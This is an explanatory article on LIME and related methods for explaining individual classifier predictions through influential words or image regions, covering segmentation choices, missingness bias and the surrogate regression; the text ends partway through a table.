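# Explaining a Classifier's Decision by Its Most Influential Words or Image Regions

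## What these explanations show and what they are meant to tell the reader

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of several classes, usually with a probability for each. It might sort an email into "spam" or "not spam", or match a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. Many classifiers do so many internal calculations that nobody can follow how they reached a particular answer. A common remedy is to show the user the few parts of the input that most influenced the answer. These may appear as a ranked list of words, as coloured words in the text itself, or as the photograph with everything but the important regions blanked out. An explanation of a single prediction like this is called local, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which three researchers at the University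 of Washington published in 2016, made these displays popular.

### A classifier simple enough to explain exactly

Some classifiers come with such a list ready-made. Take one that sorts posts from an old internet discussion forum into "Atheism" and "Christianity" by counting words. The properties of the input that a classifier works from are its features, and here each feature is the count of one word. Training has given every word a number, its weight, which is positive if the word counts towards Atheism and negative if it counts against. Suppose one post contains "host" (weight +1.4), "posting" (+1.1) and "god" (−0.9), once each, and otherwise only words of weight zero. Suppose also that the model adds a constant, the bias, of −0.2 to every post. The numbers are invented. The total is

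$$s = 1.4 + 1.1 - 0.9 - 0.2 = 1.4$$

and the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns this total into a probability of 0.80 for Atheism. Without "host" the total falls to 0 and the probability to 0.50, a dead heat. The other combinations follow by the same arithmetic:

| Weighted words left in the post | Total | Probability of Atheism |
|---|---|---|
| host, posting, god | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| posting, god | 0.0 | 0.50 |
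| host, god | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| god | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| host | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| posting | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| none | −0.2 | 0.45 |

The weights explain the total completely and exactly, because the classifier only adds them up. But the probability does not change in proportion to the total, so the effect of removing a word depends on which other words are present. Removing "posting" lowers the probability by 0.23 while "host" is still in the post, and by 0.25 once "host" has been removed. If other words had already pushed the total up to 6, removing "host" would lower the probability only from 0.998 to 0.990, although its weight would still be 1.4.

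A neural network has no such list, because no number stored in it is the weight of "host". It turns each word into a long row of numbers and mixes the rows of all the words over many layers, so the effect of "host" on the output depends on the words around it. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) points out that a complex model has no single set of coefficients that holds for all inputs, but that the relation between features and output is easier to describe for one particular input. Somebody has to construct that description, for instance by altering the input and recording how the output changes. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) therefore treats every explanation of a prediction as a model itself, the "explanation model". This view is useful because it makes clear that the explanation, unlike the word-counting classifier's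 list, is an approximation and can be wrong.

### Bars, highlighted text and cropped images

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, uses all three of the usual displays. For text, it has a bar chart with one bar for each of the most relevant words. The length of a bar shows the word's weight, and its colour shows the class that the word counts towards. Next to the chart is the post with the same words highlighted, green for Christianity and magenta for Atheism. The chart shows the size of each weight but leaves out the word's context. The highlighting keeps the words in place, so a reader can see whether "posting" belongs to someone's argument or to the email header.

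A single pixel means nothing to a viewer, so the parts of an image that an explanation can keep or remove are usually superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels marked off by a segmentation algorithm. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, which the method's three inventors wrote for a general technical readership, says that LIME gives each superpixel a weight for the class in question. It then shows the superpixels with the highest positive weights as the explanation and greys out the rest of the image.

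The crop is the most striking of these displays but carries the least information. It shows a region that barely made the selection in the same way as the most influential one, and it leaves out regions that counted against the class. Some software instead colours the whole picture, which at least shows whether each region counted for or against a label. In Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, Verena Haunschmid shows a photograph of home-baked bread in a bowl, which an image network labelled "bagel" with probability 0.77 and "strawberry" with 0.04. Green marks the regions that raise the probability of a label, and red marks those that lower it.

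All of these are top-K displays, which show only the K parts with the largest weights. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 for images and to 6 for the word lists they showed to volunteers who had to choose between two classifiers.

### Sufficient parts and necessary parts

Someone who sees "posting" near the top of a list may conclude that the word was enough to produce the decision, or that the decision would have been different without it. These are separate claims. Parts of an input are sufficient if the classifier makes the same decision when everything else is removed, and necessary if the decision changes when only those parts are removed.

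In the invented post, "posting" is sufficient for Atheism, since the word alone yields a probability of 0.71, but it isn't necessary, since the classifier still gives Atheism 0.57 without it. If only the bias changes, from −0.2 to −1.5, the full post scores 0.1, a probability of 0.52, and is still classified as Atheism. But removing "posting" changes the decision to Christianity, and "posting" alone is no longer enough for Atheism. The word is now necessary but not sufficient, though its weight is still +1.1. So a ranked list of weights, even an exact one, doesn't show whether a word is necessary or sufficient.

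Researchers have defined the two notions precisely in several ways, which differ mainly in what they take "removed" to mean. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives the strictest definition of sufficiency, under which a set of features is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) requires only that the mean prediction stay within a tolerance ε of the original when the chosen features are fixed and the others are drawn from a reference distribution. Its definition of necessity demands more than a changed decision. When the chosen features vary at random, the mean prediction has to drop to about the classifier's average output when no features are fixed.

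For images, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) masks pixels and also requires that a sufficient set be minimal. Without some such condition, the whole image would count as an explanation. The same pixels can be both sufficient and necessary. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), one set of pixels is enough for the classifier to output "ladybug", and the image without those pixels is classified as "leaf beetle".

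*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) calls necessity and sufficiency "the building blocks of all successful explanations". That may be too strong, but most of the methods that led up to LIME do emphasize one or the other, though the papers describing them often don't use those terms.

### How the idea developed

In the 1970s, the designers of MYCIN, a system for diagnosing infectious diseases, already held that it had to be able to explain its conclusions. For models that learn from data, the standard tools long gave only a global view of which inputs matter across the whole training set. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, instead measured which features were most influential for one particular input. They used the gradient of the class probability at that input, which has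 one number per feature. The sign of each number shows whether the probability rises or falls when the feature increases slightly, and its size shows how fast.

Their most convincing case comes from drug discovery. They trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds, each described by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, and computed explanations for another 4,512. Nine of ten substructures that chemists knew to be toxic had positive gradients, as expected. One of the nine, the epoxide group, pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic" in almost every compound that contained it except the steroids, where its gradient was slightly below zero. Chemists had known since 1983 that the epoxide group does not make steroids mutagenic, but a global ranking of substructures would have missed this exception.

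Baehrens and colleagues themselves pointed out that the gradient is zero, and so gives no explanation, where the probability is flat, for instance deep inside a region in which the classifier is certain. The same flattening made "host" appear to have almost no effect at a total of 6. This weakness is awkward because people are most likely to act on the most confident predictions.

Taking features away altogether avoids the problem of tiny steps. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, open with a passenger of the Titanic. The base rate of survival was 32%, and a model gives this passenger 67%. That she was a woman accounts for the whole of the rise, while travelling third class and being an adult both count against her. To obtain contributions of this kind for any classifier, earlier methods had ignored one feature at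 a time and recorded the change in the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how this fails with the expression "1 OR 1". Hide the first 1 and the result is still 1, so the first value seems irrelevant. The same goes for the second, and nothing is left to explain the result. (In the terms above, each value is sufficient and neither is necessary.)

Their remedy was the Shapley value from game theory, which is a part's average contribution to the output over all orders in which the parts could be added. The chance of a 1 is 3/4 with both values hidden and 1 with both known, and the Shapley value splits this difference of 1/4 evenly, crediting each value with 1/8. Computing it was slow. Explaining a single prediction of one of their models on a medical dataset with 279 features took more than an hour, and documents have thousands of words.

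In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), Martens and Provost explain a document's classification without scoring its words. They argue that a reader who knows which words score highest still can't tell which combination of words produced the decision. Their explanation is a set of words such that removing all of them changes the class, but removing only some of them does not. They applied the method to advertising, where companies want to keep their ads off objectionable pages. The classifier stopped labeling one page as adult content when six words were removed, including "welcome" and "enter". "Welcome" is a plausible clue because adult sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age.

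*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that let users correct a classifier in response to its explanations. It sorted messages into "hockey" and "baseball" with a naive Bayes classifier, a model simple enough to display exactly, and started from only ten words. A word cloud showed which words had influenced a prediction and which topic each supported. Users could add words, delete them or drag a word's bar up or down to change its importance. In a trial with 77 people, those who had the explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked than those who could only label messages. After half an hour, their classifiers were also more accurate, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.85 against 0.77.

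That second advantage depended on the short word list. When Kulesza and colleagues recomputed the scores using every word in the labelled messages, the group without explanations, which had labelled almost four times as many messages, scored higher (0.94 to 0.87). The gain in understanding is the more robust result, and it came from explanations that were guaranteed by design to reflect the classifier accurately.

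Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the same kind of short, readable list for classifiers that nobody can display exactly. LIME removes words or regions at random, collects the classifier's outputs and fits a small linear model to them. This in effect builds a local version of the word-counting classifier for one input. *Which LIME Should I Trust?* (2025) still counts LIME among the most prominent explanation methods that work with any model, but also notes problems with its fidelity and stability.

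### A dog with a guitar

The main illustration of the approach uses a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Ribeiro and colleagues gave it to Inception, a Google image classifier, which assigned probabilities of 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador".

LIME explains each class separately, so there are three sets of weights and three crops, each showing up to ten superpixels with the rest of the picture in grey. A viewer who sees only one crop sees the evidence for only one class. The same patch can count towards "Labrador" and against "acoustic guitar".

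The top answer, "electric guitar", is wrong because the guitar is acoustic. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the error from the crop for that answer, which includes the fretboard. Their blog post *LIME*, which announced the software in April 2016, says the classifier confused the two kinds of guitar because their fretboards are very similar. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the crop should increase trust in the classifier despite the error, because the classifier isn't behaving unreasonably.

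This is plausible, but the crop doesn't quite establish it. The crop shows regions that raised the probability of "electric guitar", but the mistake was rating "electric guitar" 0.08 more probable than "acoustic guitar". If the fretboard raised both probabilities equally, it would explain why the classifier found a guitar but not why it chose the wrong kind. Explaining the mistake would require ranking the regions by the difference between their weights for the two classes, and none of the three crops uses that ranking.

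Much the same happens with another of their pictures, a tree frog holding a red heart. Inception's next predictions after "tree frog" were "pool table" and "balloon". According to the O'Reilly introduction, the frog's eyes and hands look like billiard balls on green cloth, and the heart looks like a balloon. LIME picked out the regions, but the resemblance is a human reader's interpretation, and it is so natural that readers can easily overlook that nobody tested it.

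### What the reader is supposed to take away

A crop or a list is meant first to give an intuition of, in the words of Ribeiro and colleagues, "why the model would think that class may be present". They base two kinds of trust on this intuition. The first is trust in a prediction, enough to act on it. In their example, a doctor's software suggests flu and lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this evidence with their own medical knowledge and accept or reject the suggestion. The second is trust in a model, meaning confidence that it will behave sensibly once in use.

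With the guitar, the reader should reject the prediction but think somewhat better of the classifier. A forum post from the same blog announcement shows the opposite, a correct prediction that should lower the reader's trust in the classifier. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees, here 500) separated Atheism from Christianity with 92.4% accuracy on test data, and it classified this post correctly. But the six words that LIME listed included "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP", which come from the email header. "Posting" appeared in 21.6% of the training posts, only two of them about Christianity. It is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use. The test posts had the same quirk, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. LIME's weights for "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12, so removing both words should lower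 the probability of Atheism from 0.57 to about 0.31. The announcement reports that it does, which changes the prediction to Christianity.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that one explanation reveals little about a whole model, so they propose showing users a varied selection. They also expect users to fix the problems they find. A user who discovers the header words can delete them from the data and retrain the model. If a patient's ID number appeared as a reason for a diagnosis, it would reveal that information about the answer had leaked into the training data. The researchers also deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow, to test whether people would notice the shortcut.

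Martens and Provost add that different people want different things from the same list. A customer wants a particular decision justified, a manager who has to answer for the system wants to know how it works, and a developer is looking for faults. They also separate explaining how the model works from explaining how the world works, which are easy to confuse in these displays. The epoxide result was a fact about chemistry as well as about a classifier. But when Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained another classifier on purely random data, where there was nothing to learn, their method still reported which features the classifier relied on. Those features explained its output but gave no evidence that the output was correct.

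Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to be both interpretable and locally faithful. They hold that interpretability depends on the reader's limits. Nobody can take in hundreds of weighted features, even if every weight is correct, and the features shown must be things people recognise, such as words, even if the classifier uses something else internally. A locally faithful explanation corresponds to how the model behaves on inputs close to the one being explained. They don't require faithfulness everywhere, because that is often impossible without reproducing the entire model.

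The two requirements conflict. Kulesza and colleagues had described this conflict in terms of soundness (nothing in the explanation is untrue), completeness (it omits nothing important) and the need not to overwhelm the user. Describing a model with 10,000 features by the ten that discriminate best makes it readable but leaves out information that the model uses.

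## Dividing the input into parts and removing them

LIME has to divide an input into parts before it can make altered copies of it. The choice of parts limits which explanations LIME can produce. The method of removing them can distort the classifier's output, mainly for images, because a painted-over region is still visual content that can affect the classification.

### Words

For text, the parts are the distinct words of the document. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software makes an altered copy. The software draws a random number between 1 and the number of distinct words, picks that many words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each.

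LIME gives a word a single weight, even if the word occurs several times in a text. If "posting" occurs once in an email's header and once in someone's argument, a display that highlights the word wherever it occurs colours both places alike, even if only one of them affected the classifier's output. LIME also doesn't represent phrases or word order. If "not good" affects the output as a unit, the explanation has to divide that effect between "not" and "good".

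Deleting words can also change the values of the words that remain. Mardaoui and Garreau analyse classifiers that use TF-IDF values, which are high for words frequent in the document but rare in others. The usual version scales each document's values so that their squares add up to 1. In a document of four words with equal values, each word has the value 0.5. Deleting three of them doubles the value of the fourth to 1.

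For networks that process words in sequence, one must also decide whether to close the gap left by a removed word. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) defines removal as replacing a word with a placeholder for unknown words. This keeps the other words in their positions, but the placeholder may itself affect the network's output.

### Superpixels

For dividing an image into superpixels, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed any standard segmentation algorithm. The LIME software uses one called quickshift by default, which treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for its position and three for its colour. The documentation of VLFeat, a software library for computer vision, describes the procedure:

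1. Estimate the density at each pixel, which is high if many other pixels are close to it in both position and colour.
2. Link each pixel to the nearest pixel with a higher density.
3. Cut all links longer than a chosen limit. Each group of pixels that still hangs together is a superpixel.

The user sets the size of the neighbourhood for the density estimate and the maximum length of a link, but can't directly set the number or size of the superpixels. SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) does allow this. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, start from the desired number of superpixels, k, in an image of N pixels:

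1. Place k centres on a regular grid with spacing $S=\sqrt{N/k}$, then shift each one slightly so that it doesn't sit on an edge. For 49 superpixels in an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the spacing is 32 pixels.
2. Assign each pixel to the closest centre in its surroundings.
3. Move each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels, and return to step 2. Ten rounds are enough for most images.
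4. Attach any stray pixels to a neighbouring superpixel.

"Closest" in step 2 refers to a mixture of colour and position,

$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2m^2}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in pixels and m a setting for compactness. With m = 10 and a spacing of 32, lying 16 pixels from the centre counts as much as a colour difference of 5. A large m produces compact blocks, while a small m produces irregular regions that follow the outlines in the picture more tightly.

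SLIC took 0.36 seconds to divide a small image into superpixels, and quickshift took 4.66 seconds. Both matched outlines drawn by people about equally well: 82% of the outlines lay within two pixels of a superpixel's border for SLIC, and 79% for quickshift. But neither algorithm uses information about the classifier, so a border can split the region that the classifier responds to.

### What a division into regions cannot show

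Ribeiro and colleagues note that no set of superpixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The brown tint covers the whole picture, so removing some regions leaves it in all the others, and no region holds more of the evidence than the rest. LIME would still produce weights and a crop. The crop might show a hat or an old car, and a reader would probably accept that as the reason for the label.

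Even when the evidence does have a place in the picture, its weight depends on the borders. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, calculated what LIME reports for a toy classifier that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose the superpixel borders cut the shape into p pieces, and removing a piece turns it black. LIME keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2, so all the pieces are present in a fraction $1/2^p$ of the copies. Among the copies that contain one particular piece, the fraction is $1/2^{p-1}$. If all copies count equally, the weight of that piece is twice the difference:

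$$2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}-\frac{1}{2^p}\right)=\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

A shape that lies within one superpixel therefore gets a weight of 1. If superpixel borders divide it into four pieces, each piece gets 1/8, for a total of 1/2. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on a handwritten digit and found weights close to these values. Dividing the shape could therefore drop it from a top-K display, even though the classifier is the same.

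Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, found that the way an image was divided made a large difference to LIME's explanations of a real classifier, a network that detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network had recognised, they compared LIME's most important region with an area that a person had marked as relevant. They measured overlap as the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they covered, so 1 means a perfect match. The average was 0.52 with LIME's default quickshift, 0.89 with quickshift after tuning, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with an algorithm called compact watershed. They had tuned all but the default to maximise this overlap, so the results show how much the choice of division can change an explanation but provide little evidence about which algorithm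 is most faithful to the network.

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) reports similar results from a much larger comparison, covering over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and weight calculation. The tests used three networks and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and took close to a billion calls to the classifiers. Segmentation had a significant effect on the faithfulness score. The formula for the weights had little effect, at least with thousands of random samples per image, where LIME's formula and three others scored between 24.0 and 25.8. With only 50 samples, the formula mattered more, and LIME's scored 6.8 compared with 16.0 for a simple comparison of averages.

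### Scanned documents

Superpixel algorithms were a reasonable choice for natural photographs, in which a patch of similar colour often belongs to one object, but a scanned page is mostly white with small dark marks. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier's predictions for scanned invoices, budgets and forms. The classifier, which sorts pages into 16 types, was a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained on 320,000 scans.

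They compared superpixels with text boxes, the rectangles that text-recognition software draws around the pieces of text it finds. They also tried a plain grid of 16 rectangles, and text boxes with the whole background added as one further part. Their results on three measures were:

| Division of the page | Consistency across runs | Fit of the surrogate | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |
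| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes plus background | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 |

Consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page. It would be 1 if every run ranked the parts in the same order. The fit is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear surrogate model reproduces. The insertion score is high if the class probability rises quickly as the parts are added back to a blank page, starting with the most important.

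Text boxes beat both superpixel algorithms on all three measures, but the plain grid, which ignores the text, was the most consistent. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with a fine grid of 30 × 10 cells, consistency fell to 0.615, below SLIC. So part of the gain in consistency probably comes from having fewer parts to estimate. The text boxes' insertion score dropped from 0.764 to 0.179 once the background became a removable part, which suggests that they had scored so well partly because the rest of the page always stayed visible.

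Many of these scans carry an identification code specific to the type of document. Earlier studies had found that classifiers often use these codes as a shortcut and lose accuracy when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. On 15 of them, the version with text boxes ranked the code as the most important part. On the same 15 pages, SLIC placed the code among its top five regions only 5 times. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, too low to appear in a top-K display.

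A code is small, and SLIC tends to merge it with the blank paper around it. Somebody checking this classifier with ordinary superpixels would probably have missed the shortcut on most of these pages. The count is biased towards the text boxes, though, because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 pages by the text boxes' ranking, which leaves out any page where the code ranked high with SLIC but not with the text boxes.

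### Regions that match objects

Text boxes help because they follow the structure of a page, and several researchers have looked for an equivalent for photographs. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lists cases where superpixels fail, such as image noise, zebra stripes and objects partly hidden behind others, and lets the user draw the regions by hand instead. A doctor can then outline a skin lesion as one part, but drawing regions takes work for every image and restricts the explanation to regions the user thought of.

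*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) automates this with Segment Anything, a large neural network trained to outline objects. The network produces overlapping regions at several levels, for instance a whole car as well as its doors and windscreen. The method discards regions smaller than 500 pixels, arranges the others in a tree with the larger ones at the top, and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest region. LIME first calculates weights for the large regions. If the user wants more detail, the method splits the most important ones into their components and calculates the weights again.

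The resulting explanations are easier to read, since they show an airliner instead of an irregular patch of fuselage and sky. But if the whole airliner is one part, LIME can only show that the airliner mattered, even if the classifier used only the tail. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not match how the model works, so they measured faithfulness as well as asking users.

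No division suits every classifier, so researchers should at least state which one they used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images of tissue, calls LIME "highly sensitive to segmentation choices" and recommends reporting those choices. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether two explanations differ because of the classifiers or because of how the inputs were divided.

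### Removing a region leaves a hole to fill

A text is still a valid input after a word is deleted. Most image classifiers in LIME's early years were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a complete rectangle of pixels. Every pixel needs a value, so "removing" a region means filling it with other values. A black square, for example, adds a dark shape with sharp edges to the input.

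Ribeiro and colleagues greyed the regions out. The later software by default fills each superpixel with its own mean colour, which is less conspicuous. But Garreau and Mardaoui point out that if a region already looks much like its mean colour, the replacement hardly changes the picture. LIME can then give the region a weight near zero even though the classifier depends on it. This is likely to happen often, because superpixel algorithms look for regions of uniform colour, such as a patch of clear blue sky.

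More conspicuous fills cause the opposite problem. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) shows a photograph that a classifier labelled "freight car" with probability 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered the probability to 0.391, but when LIME greyed out regions of the background and left the car in view, the probability fell to 0.003. The classifier had probably never encountered a photograph full of grey patches and responded to the patches, so the larger drop is weak evidence that the background mattered more than the car.

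The classifier's answers on LIME's altered copies support this. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 such copies, made from 200 photographs. For about 20.5% of them, the classifier's top answer was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), three of its thousand classes.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the effect missingness bias and measured it systematically in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out square patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50's predictions changed. With half of each picture gone, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least conspicuous parts of the picture first.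 Once a quarter of the picture was gone, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original object.

LIME's image version removes far more than a quarter of the image. With 100 superpixels and an even chance of keeping each, a typical copy is missing about 50, and fewer than one copy in a thousand is missing under 35. Most of the predictions LIME collects therefore come from the range where Jain and colleagues found that the network responded to the black patches.

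They also tested how this affects the explanations by running LIME with eight fill colours (black, white and the six strongest mixtures of red, green and blue) and comparing the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. These regions agreed barely more than randomly chosen ones would. Bright magenta is a harsher fill than most people would choose, and the eight colours did not include the software's default, which is each region's own mean colour. But when Jain and colleagues filled the patches with the dataset's average colour or with random colours, the network's answers shifted in much the same way as with black.

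### Blurred and generated fills

Blurring a region changes the image less than painting over it, and Jain and colleagues found that it reduces the bias. But it leaves much of the evidence in place. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. In another test, they blurred or greyed out only the bird in 1,000 bird photographs. A classifier that recognised 92.3% of the originals still recognised 26.4% of the blurred versions and 13.3% of the greyed-out ones, presumably helped by the bird's outline, which remained visible.

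Their own method uses a generative network to fill the gap with plausible content, such as branches or sky in place of the bird. Recognition then fell to 8.9%. Random noise lowered it further, to 4.4%, but noise looks nothing like a real photograph, so low recognition alone doesn't make a fill good. Generated content can remove the evidence and still leave the kind of picture the classifier was trained on.

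LIME's explanations were more stable with these generated fills than with grey ones. In a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, the classifier's top answer for four of five copies with grey fills was "paper towel", and the explanations changed with every new set of random copies. With generated fills, the probability of "kuvasz" stayed high unless the dog's eye was missing, and LIME picked out the eye each time. Across 1,000 photographs, generated fills also gave more consistent explanations on average, especially with 150 superpixels instead of 50, but grey fills were often more stable for birds and medium-sized objects.

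Generated fills depend on a second network, which has its own weaknesses. The network that Agarwal and Nguyen used replaced objects well when the background was visible, but when it had to generate the background from the object alone, it added feathers and beaks to the surroundings. This is a concern for LIME, whose random copies often lack much of the background. The network also took about 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics card, which adds more than three minutes to an explanation with 1,000 copies.

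### Leaving the region out altogether

Jain and colleagues avoided the fill by using a different kind of classifier, a vision transformer. It cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a row of numbers that also records the square's position. Its later layers process the tokens as a set of any size, so one can remove a region by dropping its tokens before they reach those layers. The network then calculates its answer from the remaining tokens, with no black square or grey patch in place of the region.

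When tokens were dropped, the transformer kept its original prediction even with large parts of a picture missing, and its predictions stayed spread over all the classes. When its prediction for the flatworm did change, it changed to "sea slug", a similar animal.

The explanations no longer depend on the fill colour because there is no fill. A better test of the explanations is to remove the regions that LIME ranked highest. This changed more of the transformer's decisions than removing randomly chosen regions did, but for the ResNet the two kinds of removal had almost the same effect.

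Some of the improvement comes from the transformer itself, which was much less biased than the ResNet even when Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of dropping their tokens. Dropping tokens worked better still. But superpixels don't follow the transformer's grid of square patches, so Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a removed superpixel touched, which removes somewhat more of the image than intended. Dropping tokens also requires changing how the network runs, whereas LIME's main attraction is that it needs only the model's outputs.

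Convolutional networks can get a similar benefit from training. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on pictures with half of the patches blacked out, so that such pictures were no longer unlike its training data. This removed much of the bias, and LIME's explanations became distinguishable from random ones. But these explanations are of the retrained network, which may use different evidence than the original network did.

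### Correcting the answers afterwards

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) proposes correcting the network's outputs without changing the network itself. Its opening example is a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out regions unrelated to the tumour changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still fully visible.

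They measure the bias by how far the class frequencies shift when parts go missing at random, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(c) is the share of altered inputs that the classifier assigns to class c, and Q(c) the share of intact ones, the bias is

$$\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

If a classifier labels half of the intact scans healthy but 90% of the altered ones, this measure is about 0.37. It is 0 if the proportion stays the same.

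Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, replaces the scores z, which the network computes just before turning them into probabilities, with Wz + b. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for all inputs. They choose W and b so that the corrected answers to altered inputs match the network's answers to the intact originals as closely as possible. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing parts, because the bias grows as more parts are missing.

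On medical images, text and tables, this simple correction often reduced the bias more than retraining the network or changing its architecture did, though retraining worked better on brain scans. LIME's rankings also improved, and the regions it ranked highest better preserved the original prediction on their own. Jain and colleagues had assumed that words are easy to remove, but Sridhar and colleagues also found a bias to correct when they replaced words with a placeholder in medical exam questions for a language model.

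MCal needs the network's scores, which some commercial services don't provide. With a thousand classes, W and b contain about a million numbers, so the correction may fit its training examples too closely unless the user simplifies W. A more basic problem is that the fitting pushes every altered input towards the original decision, including scans in which the removal covered the tumour, where a change to "healthy" would be right. Because the correction uses only the scores, it cannot treat those scans differently from the rest.

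## Turning the classifier's answers into weights

LIME fits a linear regression to the classifier's answers on the altered copies, which gives each part one weight. The meaning of a weight depends on the regression's settings, and two classifiers that work in opposite ways can get the same weights.

### The regression step by step

Suppose the input has d parts. LIME describes each altered copy by a row z of d zeros and ones, with a 1 for every part still present, so the original is a row of ones. To explain one class, it does the following:

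1. Draw n altered copies by removing parts at random.
2. Ask the classifier for the probability of the class on each copy, f(z).
3. Give each copy a sample weight π(z), which is higher the closer the copy is to the original. (Sample weights belong to copies, and the weights in the explanation belong to parts.)
4. Fit the linear surrogate $g(z)=b_0+b_1z_1+\dots+b_dz_d$ to the classifier's answers, so that errors on copies with a high sample weight count for more. The coefficients $b_1,\dots,b_d$ are the weights of the parts.

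Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a single minimisation:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

G is the family of permitted surrogates, in this case linear models. The sum measures how badly the surrogate imitates the classifier, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ω is infinite for any surrogate that uses more than K parts, which makes K a hard limit.

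Finding the best surrogate with K parts would mean comparing far too many combinations, so the algorithm approximates it. It first picks the K parts with Lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and therefore sets many of them to exactly zero. It then calculates the parts' weights with ordinary least squares.

Two theoretical analyses of the later software, Garreau and Mardaoui for images and Mardaoui and Garreau for text, omit this selection. They study the software's default, ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients and so pulls every coefficient towards zero without eliminating any. With the default settings the pull is weak, about 1% for a typical image, so both analyses treat the fit as weighted least squares without the penalty.

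By default, LIME uses 1,000 copies for images and 5,000 for text, and the manual for its R version lists the same numbers. Nearly all the computing time goes into querying the classifier. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

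### How local the explanation is

The function that turns distance into a sample weight is called the kernel. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the kernel's width. They suggest different distances for text and images, but the software that the two analyses describe uses the cosine distance for both. If a copy lacks a fraction t of the parts, its cosine distance from the original is $1-\sqrt{1-t}$, and its sample weight is

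$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

with a default width ν of 0.25. This gives:

| Share of parts removed | Distance | Sample weight |
|---|---|---|
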